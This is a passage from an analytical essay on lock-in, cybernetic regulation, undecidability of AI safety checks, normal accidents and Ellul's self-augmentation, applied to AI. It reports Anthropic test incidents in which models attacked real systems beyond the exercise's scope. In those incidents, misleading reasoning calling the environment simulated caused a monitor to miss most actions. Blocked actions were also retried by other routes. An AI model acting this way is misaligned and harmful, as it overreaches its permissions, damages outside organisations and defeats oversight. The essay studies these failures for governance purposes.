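Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism seriously weakens the claim that Dvorak's keyboard is far better than QWERTY. According to Puffert, they put its advantage at two to six percent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. They also appear to be right that retraining would cost more than it gained. But Puffert notes that they never addressed David's account that QWERTY won through typing instruction offered by third parties. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, also challenges David, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time and place.

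The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether the market had failed, and they counted an outcome as a failure only if fixing it would be worth the cost. Collingridge was concerned that this cost rises over time. A society may be right to keep a poor technology because replacing it has become too expensive, but it has still lost a choice it once had. Although the keyboard is weak evidence that markets lead people to adopt bad technologies, it is reasonable evidence that habits formed in a few years can outlast their original purpose by more than a century.

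### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes used the idea of technological momentum to reconcile the view that society shapes technology with the view that technology shapes society. He thought each is true at a different time. People can direct a young system fairly freely, but as it grows, it acquires equipment, trained staff, suppliers and customers, and becomes much harder to direct.

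Unlike Arthur, Hughes gave a large role to organisations that look for ways to keep going. In a 1969 study of the German chemical industry, he described engineers who had learned to make ammonia under high pressure. After the First World War they looked for other uses for their skills and plant, and began making methanol and then petrol from coal. Their company's commitment to synthetic petrol, which could not compete with cheap oil, helped bring it into an agreement with the Nazi government in 1933.

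If Hughes is right, asking whether people control a technology is too vague without saying when. An old system can become adjustable again after a change of ownership, a crisis or a new source of demand, although those who want to change it may have to wait a long time and cannot choose the moment. North American railways used six different track widths in the 1870s, but quickly agreed on one once long-distance traffic made the differences expensive. Nationalisation ended the British coal wagons.

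### What is already entrenched in AI

Several of these sources of entrenchment are now visible in AI, where the sums are unusually large. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, after spending about $410 billion in 2025.

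Spending on data centres commits their owners to selling large amounts of computing, but not to any particular AI design, because a data centre can run many different models. The bigger obstacle to change may be that lenders and shareholders need AI revenue to grow for years. Data centres are easier to stop before construction, as local votes against them have shown.

Dependence on the software is also growing. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) wrote that about half of Americans used AI daily, mostly through free products from a few large companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. An AI developer is not a typical employer, but its engineers now organise their work around the model, much as typists and offices once organised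 theirs around a keyboard.

As with the car, many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes. Robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world are at an earlier stage. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) argues that how quickly public institutions notice and respond will determine whether they can limit job losses and safety risks before these become entrenched.

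Much about AI is still easy to change, especially the rules around it. Sanders and Schneier want regulators to let people move their personal data from one AI service to another. An assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user, so it becomes harder to leave with use, as in Arthur's model. Such a rule is easier to introduce before people have built up years of data. Courts are still deciding who is liable for what AI systems do, and one has already held Air Canada to a promise made by its customer service AI. States could tax AI companies to pay for the harms they cause. Governments can also fund public alternatives, as Switzerland has done with its Apertus model.

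Sanders and Schneier point out that similar choices were available for social media almost 20 years ago and that Americans never debated them. Their account also includes a case where late control was possible, though expensive. Europe adopted comprehensive privacy rules long after the large platforms had become established, and American companies now go to great lengths to comply with them for European customers.

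### Choosing technologies that are easy to correct

Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve his dilemma. He took from Popper the view that people will always make mistakes, and proposed that they choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and fix. Genus and Stirling describe several qualities that he looked for:

- Corrigibility, which means that people can readily correct specific errors.
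- Low control cost, which is what it costs to apply a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken.
- Flexibility, which people keep by having other options available.
- Insensitivity to error, which means that a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little compared with having chosen correctly.

He also identified warning signs of inflexibility: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Using many small units may lose economies of scale, but a society that has made a mistake can replace them a few at a time.

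AI models do fairly well by these standards when a company runs them on its own servers, because it can quickly withdraw a faulty model or restore an older one, and it usually replaces its models within months anyway. The data centres behind them do badly because they are large, expensive and specialised, and some of the leases will outlast many generations of models.

Collingridge described what he called the hedging circle in energy planning. Planners feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they built extra power stations in case demand grew. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply by using more, so the generous forecast came true and seemed to justify the next one. AI companies may be subject to the same circle. A company that fears running out of computing power has the same reason to overbuild, and cheap computing would encourage people to find uses for it. High demand in a few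 years would then be poor evidence that the original forecasts were sound.

How much harm an AI model's errors cause depends on how the model is used. A chatbot's bad film recommendation does almost no harm because a person can ignore it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* warns that in critical infrastructure, people may recognise a problem only after significant harm has occurred. The same model can therefore pass Collingridge's test of insensitivity to error in one setting and fail it in another, which suggests applying the test to uses as well as to models.

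His criteria can also conflict. When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. This adds flexibility, because users no longer depend on one supplier, but it also makes errors much harder to correct, because nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, errors are easier to correct, but users depend on that developer.

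Genus and Stirling raise two further difficulties with the remedy. Small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change that seem to need rapid, large-scale action. Collingridge also said little about how the people affected by a technology could gain real influence over decisions about it. The second difficulty is more pressing for AI. A company can correct its own model at low cost, but this does not help people outside the company unless they can detect the error and make the company act.

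## What a regulator must know, and how fast it must act

People can correct a technology's errors only if someone notices them and can respond suitably in time. Cybernetics studies what such a regulator needs, whether it is a thermostat, an engineer or a government agency. W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses it must have, and Norbert Wiener argued that its responses to a fast machine may come too late. Modern AI is harder to regulate because it is opaque. Computer scientists have also proved that no general method can check every program for safety.

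### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby, a British psychiatrist, turned requisite variety, one of the four requirements of control, into a theorem. Suppose cold spells lower a house's temperature by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and the heater has three settings, which raise it by 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The owner leaves the heater off for a drop of 1 to 4 degrees, adds 4 degrees for a drop of 5 to 8, and adds 8 for anything larger. The house always ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too cold, so the owner has reduced twelve possible outcomes to four.

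No other choice of three settings would leave fewer. Ashby assumed that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With the heater on one setting, for example, drops of 5 and 6 degrees leave the house at different temperatures. Two disturbances can therefore end in the same outcome only if the regulator answers them differently. With three responses, at most three disturbances can share an outcome, so twelve disturbances leave at least 12 / 3 = 4 outcomes. In general:

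- number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

To keep the house at exactly one temperature, the owner would need twelve settings.

The online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, in its entry *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives the result on a logarithmic scale, where division becomes subtraction:

- V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses. In the heater example, 3.58 bits of disturbance minus 1.58 bits of response leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. K stands for buffering, which absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to act. Thick walls might turn any outdoor drop of 1 to 4 degrees into the same small drop indoors. Ashby's assumption would then no longer hold, and the owner would need fewer settings. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease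 its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

The theorem constrains the number of outcomes but doesn't determine whether they are bad. A house that is never more than 4 degrees too cold may be comfortable enough. So the theorem doesn't rule out a small agency regulating a large industry with many products. The agency can add responses, add buffers or reduce the disturbances. A speed limit, for instance, narrows the range of situations that drivers and traffic police have to handle.

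The regulator also has to know which response to choose. If the owner picked heater settings at random, the house could end up anywhere from 7 degrees too warm to 12 degrees too cold, which is 20 possible outcomes, compared with 12 if the heater had stayed off. According to another Principia Cybernetica entry, *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, more variety makes the choice harder and requires more knowledge. The entry cites a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The model can be very simple, and here a thermometer reading and three rules are enough.

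### Corrections that come too late

Chin and colleagues count too little reaction time as a lack of variety, since a response that nobody can make in time is not available. Wiener (1960) gave the classic argument about speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand every part of any machine they build, but this may take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task, and their criticism would then come too late to matter. Similarly, a driver whose senses report a wall too slowly will hit it before braking.

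An off switch is little use to operators who don't know when to press it. Wiener compared such operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. His plainest example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner might be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is not cleverer than its owner, so the argument does not depend on machines that outthink people.

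Late corrections can also make an error worse. Let x(t) be the error at step t, and suppose a regulator removes a fraction k of the error it observed d steps ago:

- x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Anyone adjusting a shower with a long pipe is in this position. The table shows what happens when k is 0.8 and an error of 10 appears at step 0.

| Step | No delay | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
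| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

Without a delay, the error almost disappears in three steps. With a one-step delay, it swings back and forth but slowly shrinks. With a two-step delay, the swings grow because the regulator keeps correcting an error that has already shrunk. By step 3 the error has fallen to 2, but the regulator is still acting on old readings of 10, so it subtracts 8 twice more and creates a larger error in the opposite direction.

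The error dies away only if k is below 2 when there is no delay, below 1 when the delay is one step, and below about 0.62 when it is two. These limits come from solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ, which shrink only if z has a size below 1. A delay of one step gives z² − z + k = 0, whose two roots multiply to k. Once k exceeds 1/4, the roots are complex and both have size √k, so the error shrinks only if k is below 1. For a delay of d steps the limit is 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)), so a regulator that is ten steps late must correct less than 15 percent of the error at each step.

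A slow regulator can therefore succeed by making small corrections, provided the error does not grow in the meantime. If the uncorrected error would multiply by a at every step, the equation becomes x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−d), and a correction that is too small also fails. With a delay of one step, no value of k works if the uncorrected error would at least double each step, and with a delay of two steps, none works if it would grow by half or more.

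Knowledge can partly make up for slowness. A regulator that knows how the error behaves, and remembers its own recent corrections, can calculate the present error from an old reading and stop before it overshoots. It still can't allow for anything new that has happened since the reading.

Another remedy is to slow down whatever needs regulating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by that spring the company was producing training environments (simulated tasks that reward a model for success) faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults and reinstated those only after fixing them. Even then, human reviewers mistook some automated warnings for false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use longer.

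### Why trained models are opaque

Wiener saw an early form of machine learning in a draughts program at IBM. People chose the factors it considered, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and the machine adjusted the weight of each factor based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought such methods keep designers and operators from effectively understanding many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. But someone could at least read the list of weights and see whether mobility now counted for more than before.

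Training a large language model begins with billions of numbers set largely at random. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have reduced it. After an enormous number of repetitions the model predicts well, but nobody has given any of the numbers a meaning. A concept usually involves many numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many concepts, so although the developer can look at every number, inspecting them one at a time reveals little about what they do together.

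In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) thinks a science of how AI works is possible. He expects the physics of complex systems to help explain how large networks learn and compute, and neuroscience to provide further clues.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL worry more about the time available. In a 2026 *Science* editorial, reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that there is a "narrowing window to understand AI". AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, which leaves people further from the details. AI is also getting better at modelling people, including their fear, uncertainty and need to belong.

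Their second trend matters more given Conant and Ashby's result. If regulating something well requires a model of it, an AI system that models people better than they model it is better placed to steer them than they are to steer it. However, they describe the trend in an editorial, which need not include measurements. Researchers can also use AI to study AI, so the progress that makes AI models more complicated may also provide better tools for explaining them.

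### Why no program can check every program

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on using computers to do the checking that people cannot. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never giving a harmful answer. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, but safety depends on behaviour.

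Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
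3. The new program harms people only if T eventually stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

Turing's proof uses a similar method. If a program could predict whether any given program will stop, someone could write another program that runs this predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

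Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Guaranteeing its safety would then require a checker that cannot exist, so they conclude that nobody can compute a strategy for total containment. They accept that approximate methods might work, at best with a very small error rate that is never zero.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that some programs are predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people want to know about particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

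The difference matters in practice because a checker does not have to give a verdict on every program. It can return "safe" when it finds a proof and "don't know" otherwise. Such a checker never approves an unsafe program, though it will fail to approve some safe ones. An operator who runs only approved programs never has to settle the undecidable cases.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers prove some software correct, such as programs for train scheduling, but think these techniques are too restrictive for machines meant to help with epidemics or poverty. CSER replies that even an AI more capable than humans need not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle. CSER is right about the logic, but it is still an open question whether engineers can restrict an AI enough to prove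 it safe and still keep it useful, and computability theory does not settle it.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends one restricted design, in which developers build AI from parts with proven properties and make sure that it always stops. If the AI accepts inputs of L bits, someone could in principle test all 2^L of them. But a 300-bit input, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

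A less demanding method is to have a second program judge each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system is then certain to satisfy the judge. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. They also warn that the guarantee may be lost if a program runs such a model repeatedly as an agent that acts on its own earlier results. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps would make checking possible again.

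In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that such a check covers a system only at one moment. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next change. A second AI that supervises the first would need supervision too. But this is again a result about all systems, and a designer could let an AI make only those changes that come with a proof of safety. He fairly describes such schemes as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, but people accept the same kind of sacrifice when they build a train signalling system.

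Even a correct proof depends on its assumptions about the world. A proof that a program can do no damage on an isolated network is worthless if someone has left the network connected.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how such ordinary faults combine. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine two features. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which each event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to pause or improvise.

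Complex interaction lets small faults combine unexpectedly, and tight coupling lets the results spread before anyone understands what is happening. A university has many complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely become disasters. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. Perrow called accidents "normal" when they follow from the structure of a system, however rare they are. He also thought the two features require opposite kinds of management, because operators need freedom to investigate strange interactions, but tight coupling requires them to follow centrally set procedures. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

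Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that well-trained organisations can run such systems for years with very few accidents. The risk of an accident therefore depends on more than a system's structure, though a long run without accidents cannot prove that a rare one will never happen.

Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking ability are a recent case. The company ran the models without their usual safeguards in simulated networks built by an outside partner. It told them they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, neither of which knew about the connection. By September, Anthropic had identified four incidents, one as early as January, in which models had broken into real organisations'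 systems.

These events are a good example of complex interaction. An open connection might have done no harm in a test with clear boundaries. Here it combined with a false statement that there was no connection, and with exercises that did not specify which systems were off limits. One fictional target also shared its name with a real company. Models attacked real systems as though those systems were part of the exercise.

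The safeguards could also interact. Anthropic later tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitor would probably have missed the most serious one. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning wrongly described the environment as simulated and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

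Tight coupling describes these incidents less well. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had time to stop it. But Anthropic acknowledged in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and did so afterwards. It found the first three incidents in July, when a disclosure by OpenAI led it to examine 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. This is closer to Wiener's ataxia than to Perrow's runaway accident, since the company could have stopped the runs but had no signal to do so. One incident did have a tightly coupled stage, in which something a model had published spread automatically to 15 outside systems in less than an hour.

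The accidents were also probably not inevitable. Anthropic believes none would have happened if the test networks had been isolated as intended, and a check before each test could have revealed the open connection. A defender of Perrow could answer that someone can always name the missing check afterwards. The misconfiguration looks like an ordinary, preventable fault. The models' response to it was harder to foresee, and the company had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits.

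The models' opacity then made the accidents hard to diagnose. In July, Anthropic thought the problem was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because their written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew this judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

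The company had the model, the records of its training and a full transcript, but could not find a single root cause. The company itself gave this account of its failure, and it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate.

### Controlling what nobody fully understands

People control many things without understanding how they work, as Amodei's comparison with a gardener suggested. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby wrote that anyone who studies a very large system must give up hope of knowing all of it and look for partial knowledge that is enough for the purpose. Engineers, for example, design bridges without considering every atom. In a 2016 preprint of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues themselves pointed out that people run billions of programs without proof of safety. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not start a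 nuclear war, but everyone is confident that it won't. Alfonseca's group doubted that this confidence could extend to a superintelligence.

A regulator that does not fully understand a system usually controls it through limits, redundancy and simple measures. A limit such as a sealed network or a step counter reduces what the regulator has to predict. With redundancy, several safeguards must all fail before anyone is harmed. A simple measure such as temperature replaces a description that nobody could use. Anthropic took this approach in response to the incidents, isolating high-risk tests more strongly, specifying what each exercise allows, and adding a monitor that can block an action, end the test and alert a person.

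A limit works only if someone checks that it is in place, and redundancy works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss one incident in a hundred, and their failures are independent, together they will miss only one in ten thousand. But if the same false reasoning misleads both, they will miss the same incidents, and together they will still miss one in a hundred.

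Simple measures fail when they no longer track what people care about, as when the owner of Wiener's factory counts bottles produced instead of bottles sold. Ashby observed that engineers can ignore atoms because the nature of girders permits it. Unlike a girder, an AI model pursuing a task may look for a way around the controls placed on it. In limited reruns of the most serious incident, Anthropic found that the model often tried a similar action by another route when a safeguard blocked it. These attempts were simple, and the company thinks the safeguard would usually have stopped them. Newer models behaved better in a recreation of the exercise, taking severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for the earlier model. The safeguards would still have to work against more capable models.

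Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt that people should reason about AI from such extreme possibilities. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, institutions or corporate power. They recommend studying how people build AI into society. The test incidents support this advice, because a misunderstanding between two companies mattered as much as anything inside a model. But the incidents also make it harder to treat loss of control as purely speculative, since models did break into real systems while nobody was watching.

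Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on the scale of use and the harm one failure can do. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate would be excellent if each failure were minor, but unacceptable if one could kill millions of people. Bridges and phones became trustworthy partly because engineers survived early failures and learned from them. Wiener noticed that a machine can't be trained to fight a nuclear war this way, because enough experience of real war would probably wipe out humanity first. The machine would have to learn from war games, and if their rules for winning did not match what its country wanted, it might sacrifice the country's survival to win under those rules.

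## How technologies generate further technologies without a plan

Engineers may use a machine to build several others before a regulator understands the first. Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, that each technological advance supplies both the means and the need for further ones, and that nobody decides whether this growth should continue. He called the process self-augmentation. If he was right, people could control every invention they chose to examine without controlling technology as a whole.

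### Ellul's account of self-augmentation

Ellul's "technique" covers efficient methods in every field, from manufacturing to policing. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, explains why Ellul expected these methods to spread. Once people judge methods by measured efficiency, the most efficient one is adopted without anyone really deciding, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. Ellul called this automatism. Because the method succeeds, people try the same approach elsewhere, where it solves some problems and creates others that usually require more technique. For example, factories that made more goods needed new ways of selling them, and their workers moved to cities, which then needed urban planning and mass entertainment.

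Inventions also lead to others in ways nobody planned. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, which describes a project to chart the major inventions in history, connects the revolver with the film camera. Evan Zimmerman (2026), an investor who rejects determinism, notes that the light bulb developed alongside the electric utility and many of the first electrical appliances. Ellul thought progress came mostly from countless small improvements by anonymous people, and that this accumulation mattered more than the person who finally combined them.

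His claim is about techniques as a whole, so a lack of progress in one field does not refute it. He did not think technique had a will of its own, although his writing can give that impression. He also did not deny that individuals are free to refuse the efficient method, and he thought that if enough people did so, they might change society in ways nobody could foresee. But he regarded such refusals as exceptions. Heystee adds that a society that prizes efficiency pushes people who live inefficiently to its margins.

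Ellul's history of technique does not fit this account well. He traced its modern growth to five conditions that happened to coincide around 1800: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society that was easy to reshape, and a clear intention to apply technique. But he also held that neither economic nor political change now governs technical progress. Schools and workplaces keep teaching people to value efficiency, which could explain why the intention has lasted, but not why a suitable economy would no longer be necessary.

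### How fast combinations multiply

Ellul wrote that technical progress tends to be geometric, meaning it multiplies instead of growing by a fixed amount each time. One explanation is that inventors can combine techniques, as a steamboat combines a boat with a steam engine, and n techniques form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs.

| Techniques | Possible pairs | Years to try them all at 50 a year |
|---|---|---|
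| 10 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 190 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9,990 |

Doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. But progress accelerates only if successful pairs become new techniques that inventors can combine in turn.

The count includes every pair, though most, such as an umbrella and a lathe, have no useful combination. It also leaves out the people who have to test the pairs. If a society can test 50 a year, the pairs from ten techniques would take less than a year, but those from a thousand would take almost ten thousand years. Beyond a certain point, new techniques add untried ideas without speeding up invention, and the pace depends on how many researchers a society pays. Ellul could answer that industrial societies trained far more researchers and gave them instruments that made each test quicker. But governments and companies have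 to keep renewing the funding for this research, and they could cut it.

A society that can try only a small share of the possible combinations also has to select, and another society might select differently.

### Simultaneous discovery and the inevitability of AI

Inventors who had never met have often chosen the same combination. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that they mostly are. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. Its examples include the modern method of smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found in 1886, and the telephone, for which lawyers for Alexander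 Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876.

The argument has five steps:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so inventions form a "tech tree" that nobody designed.
2. Someone usually finds an invention soon after it becomes possible. By the essay's estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.
3. Societies that had no contact with each other arrived at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found that they had irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers, as the Spanish did.
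4. Humanity will therefore develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it decides. Governments can delay a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, but they cannot prevent it.
5. AI that fully replaces human workers would bring such advantages, so someone will build it.

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. Without Bell, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Simultaneous discovery is much weaker evidence that the choices of whole societies make no difference, because Hall and Héroult belonged to the same industrial civilisation and could draw on the same chemistry and sell to the same kind of buyer.

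Duplicate discoveries can be common even while many possible inventions remain unmade. Suppose that 1,000 inventors each pick one of 1,000 possible inventions at random and complete it. On average, 368 will have no inventor, 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more, so over 40 percent of the completed inventions will have more than one independent inventor. Real inventors do not choose at random, and later generations can return to what earlier ones passed over. After three such rounds, only about 50 of the 1,000 would remain unmade. But by then an earlier invention may have become entrenched, as in Arthur's model, so that nobody has a reason to make its rivals.

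Barnett and colleagues concede a good deal in the fourth step. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. If barriers can hold back a technology for decades, people have time to write laws, build defences and decide who will own it. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that the essay also overlooks the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. A civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path through the tech tree. Many people would dispute Kulveit's view that history is moving in that direction, but the essay needs some reason to rule out the possibility.

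The Cosmos Institute calls the essay's outlook "technocalvinism" and objects that it excuses people who choose to speed up harmful technologies. That may well be true, and Mechanize has an obvious interest in the essay's conclusion, but neither point shows that the conclusion is false.

### Where technological paths have diverged

The economist Matt Clancy asks what technologies would exist in a parallel world whose history split from ours soon after humans evolved. Nobody can rerun history, so the closest available test is to compare societies that developed in isolation from each other. Of the Aztecs and the Spanish, only the Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel and guns. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there used carts.

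Those wheels illustrate Winner's point that inventing something is not the same as adopting it, one of his criticisms of the idea that technology extends itself. He also objected that science is not technique. Michael Faraday, for example, showed in 1831 that a moving magnet produces an electric current, but practical generators took about forty more years. Discoveries also do not follow one another in a single line. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained in 1824 what limits their efficiency. In each case, people had to want the next step and find the means to take it.

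In *No True Scotland*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas (2026) defends using premodern societies as evidence that technology can take different paths. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant society without writing. Pacific islanders used stick charts to help them navigate. In Neolithic Britain, people living at subsistence level built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in volume to the pyramids of Giza.

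Determinists may reply that these were not truly technological civilisations. Maas finds no sound way to draw that line. Defining a civilisation as a society with stone monuments, roads and a standing army makes it circular to say that all civilisations arrived at them. Judging by what survives would miss the wooden towers that the Kushan built in what is now Peshawar, which dwarfed almost anything in Rome at the time but were burned down by lightning. A stricter test would count only the inventions that led to the industrial revolution, but historians still disagree about whether its main cause was coal, population, printing or something else.

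Stick charts serve a familiar purpose by different means, and Barnett and colleagues accept that details varied with local materials. Cahokia is a bigger problem for them because they hold that certain structures must emerge at given stages of development, and they list writing among the technologies on which separate civilisations converged. Maas grants that recent societies are a better guide to the present than ancient ones. He also quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought that capitalism had made the path of technical change much easier to explain than it was in ancient China or Rome. Heilbroner's view would strengthen the case for inevitability today, but it would contradict Ellul because it implies that the economy directs technology.

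### Whether technology is already out of control

Heystee uses Ellul to argue that people who fear losing control of a future AI overlook a loss of control that has already happened. Heystee defines a technology as out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. Modern society supposedly fits this definition because it pursues efficiency for its own sake. Most people take part willingly, and because no machine has rebelled, there is no single machine to switch off or reprogram.

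That last point is useful, since confining a dangerous AI would not stop efficient methods from spreading through offices, schools and armies. The rest of the argument has a gap, because Heystee's definition requires the process to run against human ends, and this does not follow from the fact that nobody directs it towards them. People's willing participation suggests that it does not run against them. Heystee replies that education persuades people to want what suits technique, but he does not say what their real interests are or how anyone could find out.

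Automatism also depends on someone first deciding what to be efficient at. The fastest route for a parcel truck may not be the one that burns the least fuel or causes the fewest accidents, and no one can choose among those goals by calculation. Ellul's defenders might answer that such choices are not technical, but that would make it true only by definition that technical decisions leave no room for choice, without showing how many decisions are technical.

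Ellul's main example of a step that nobody could skip is historically wrong. He claimed that nuclear energy could not have developed without the bomb, and Heystee repeats the claim. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test. The reactor was part of the American bomb project, so the link between the two came from a wartime government's decision, not a technical requirement.

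Heystee also never says who has lost control. Almost no individual could change the general drive for efficiency, but that does not mean governments acting together could not.

### AI that helps to build AI

In AI research, a technique comes closer to producing its own successor than in most other fields. Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the company's code and does a growing share of its research. The company estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The amount of code the company added per engineer each day had grown more than 45-fold since 2024. These figures describe how much work the models do, not how much faster they improve.

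METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the second question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held roughly fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team's main measure was an index of test scores that included unreleased models.

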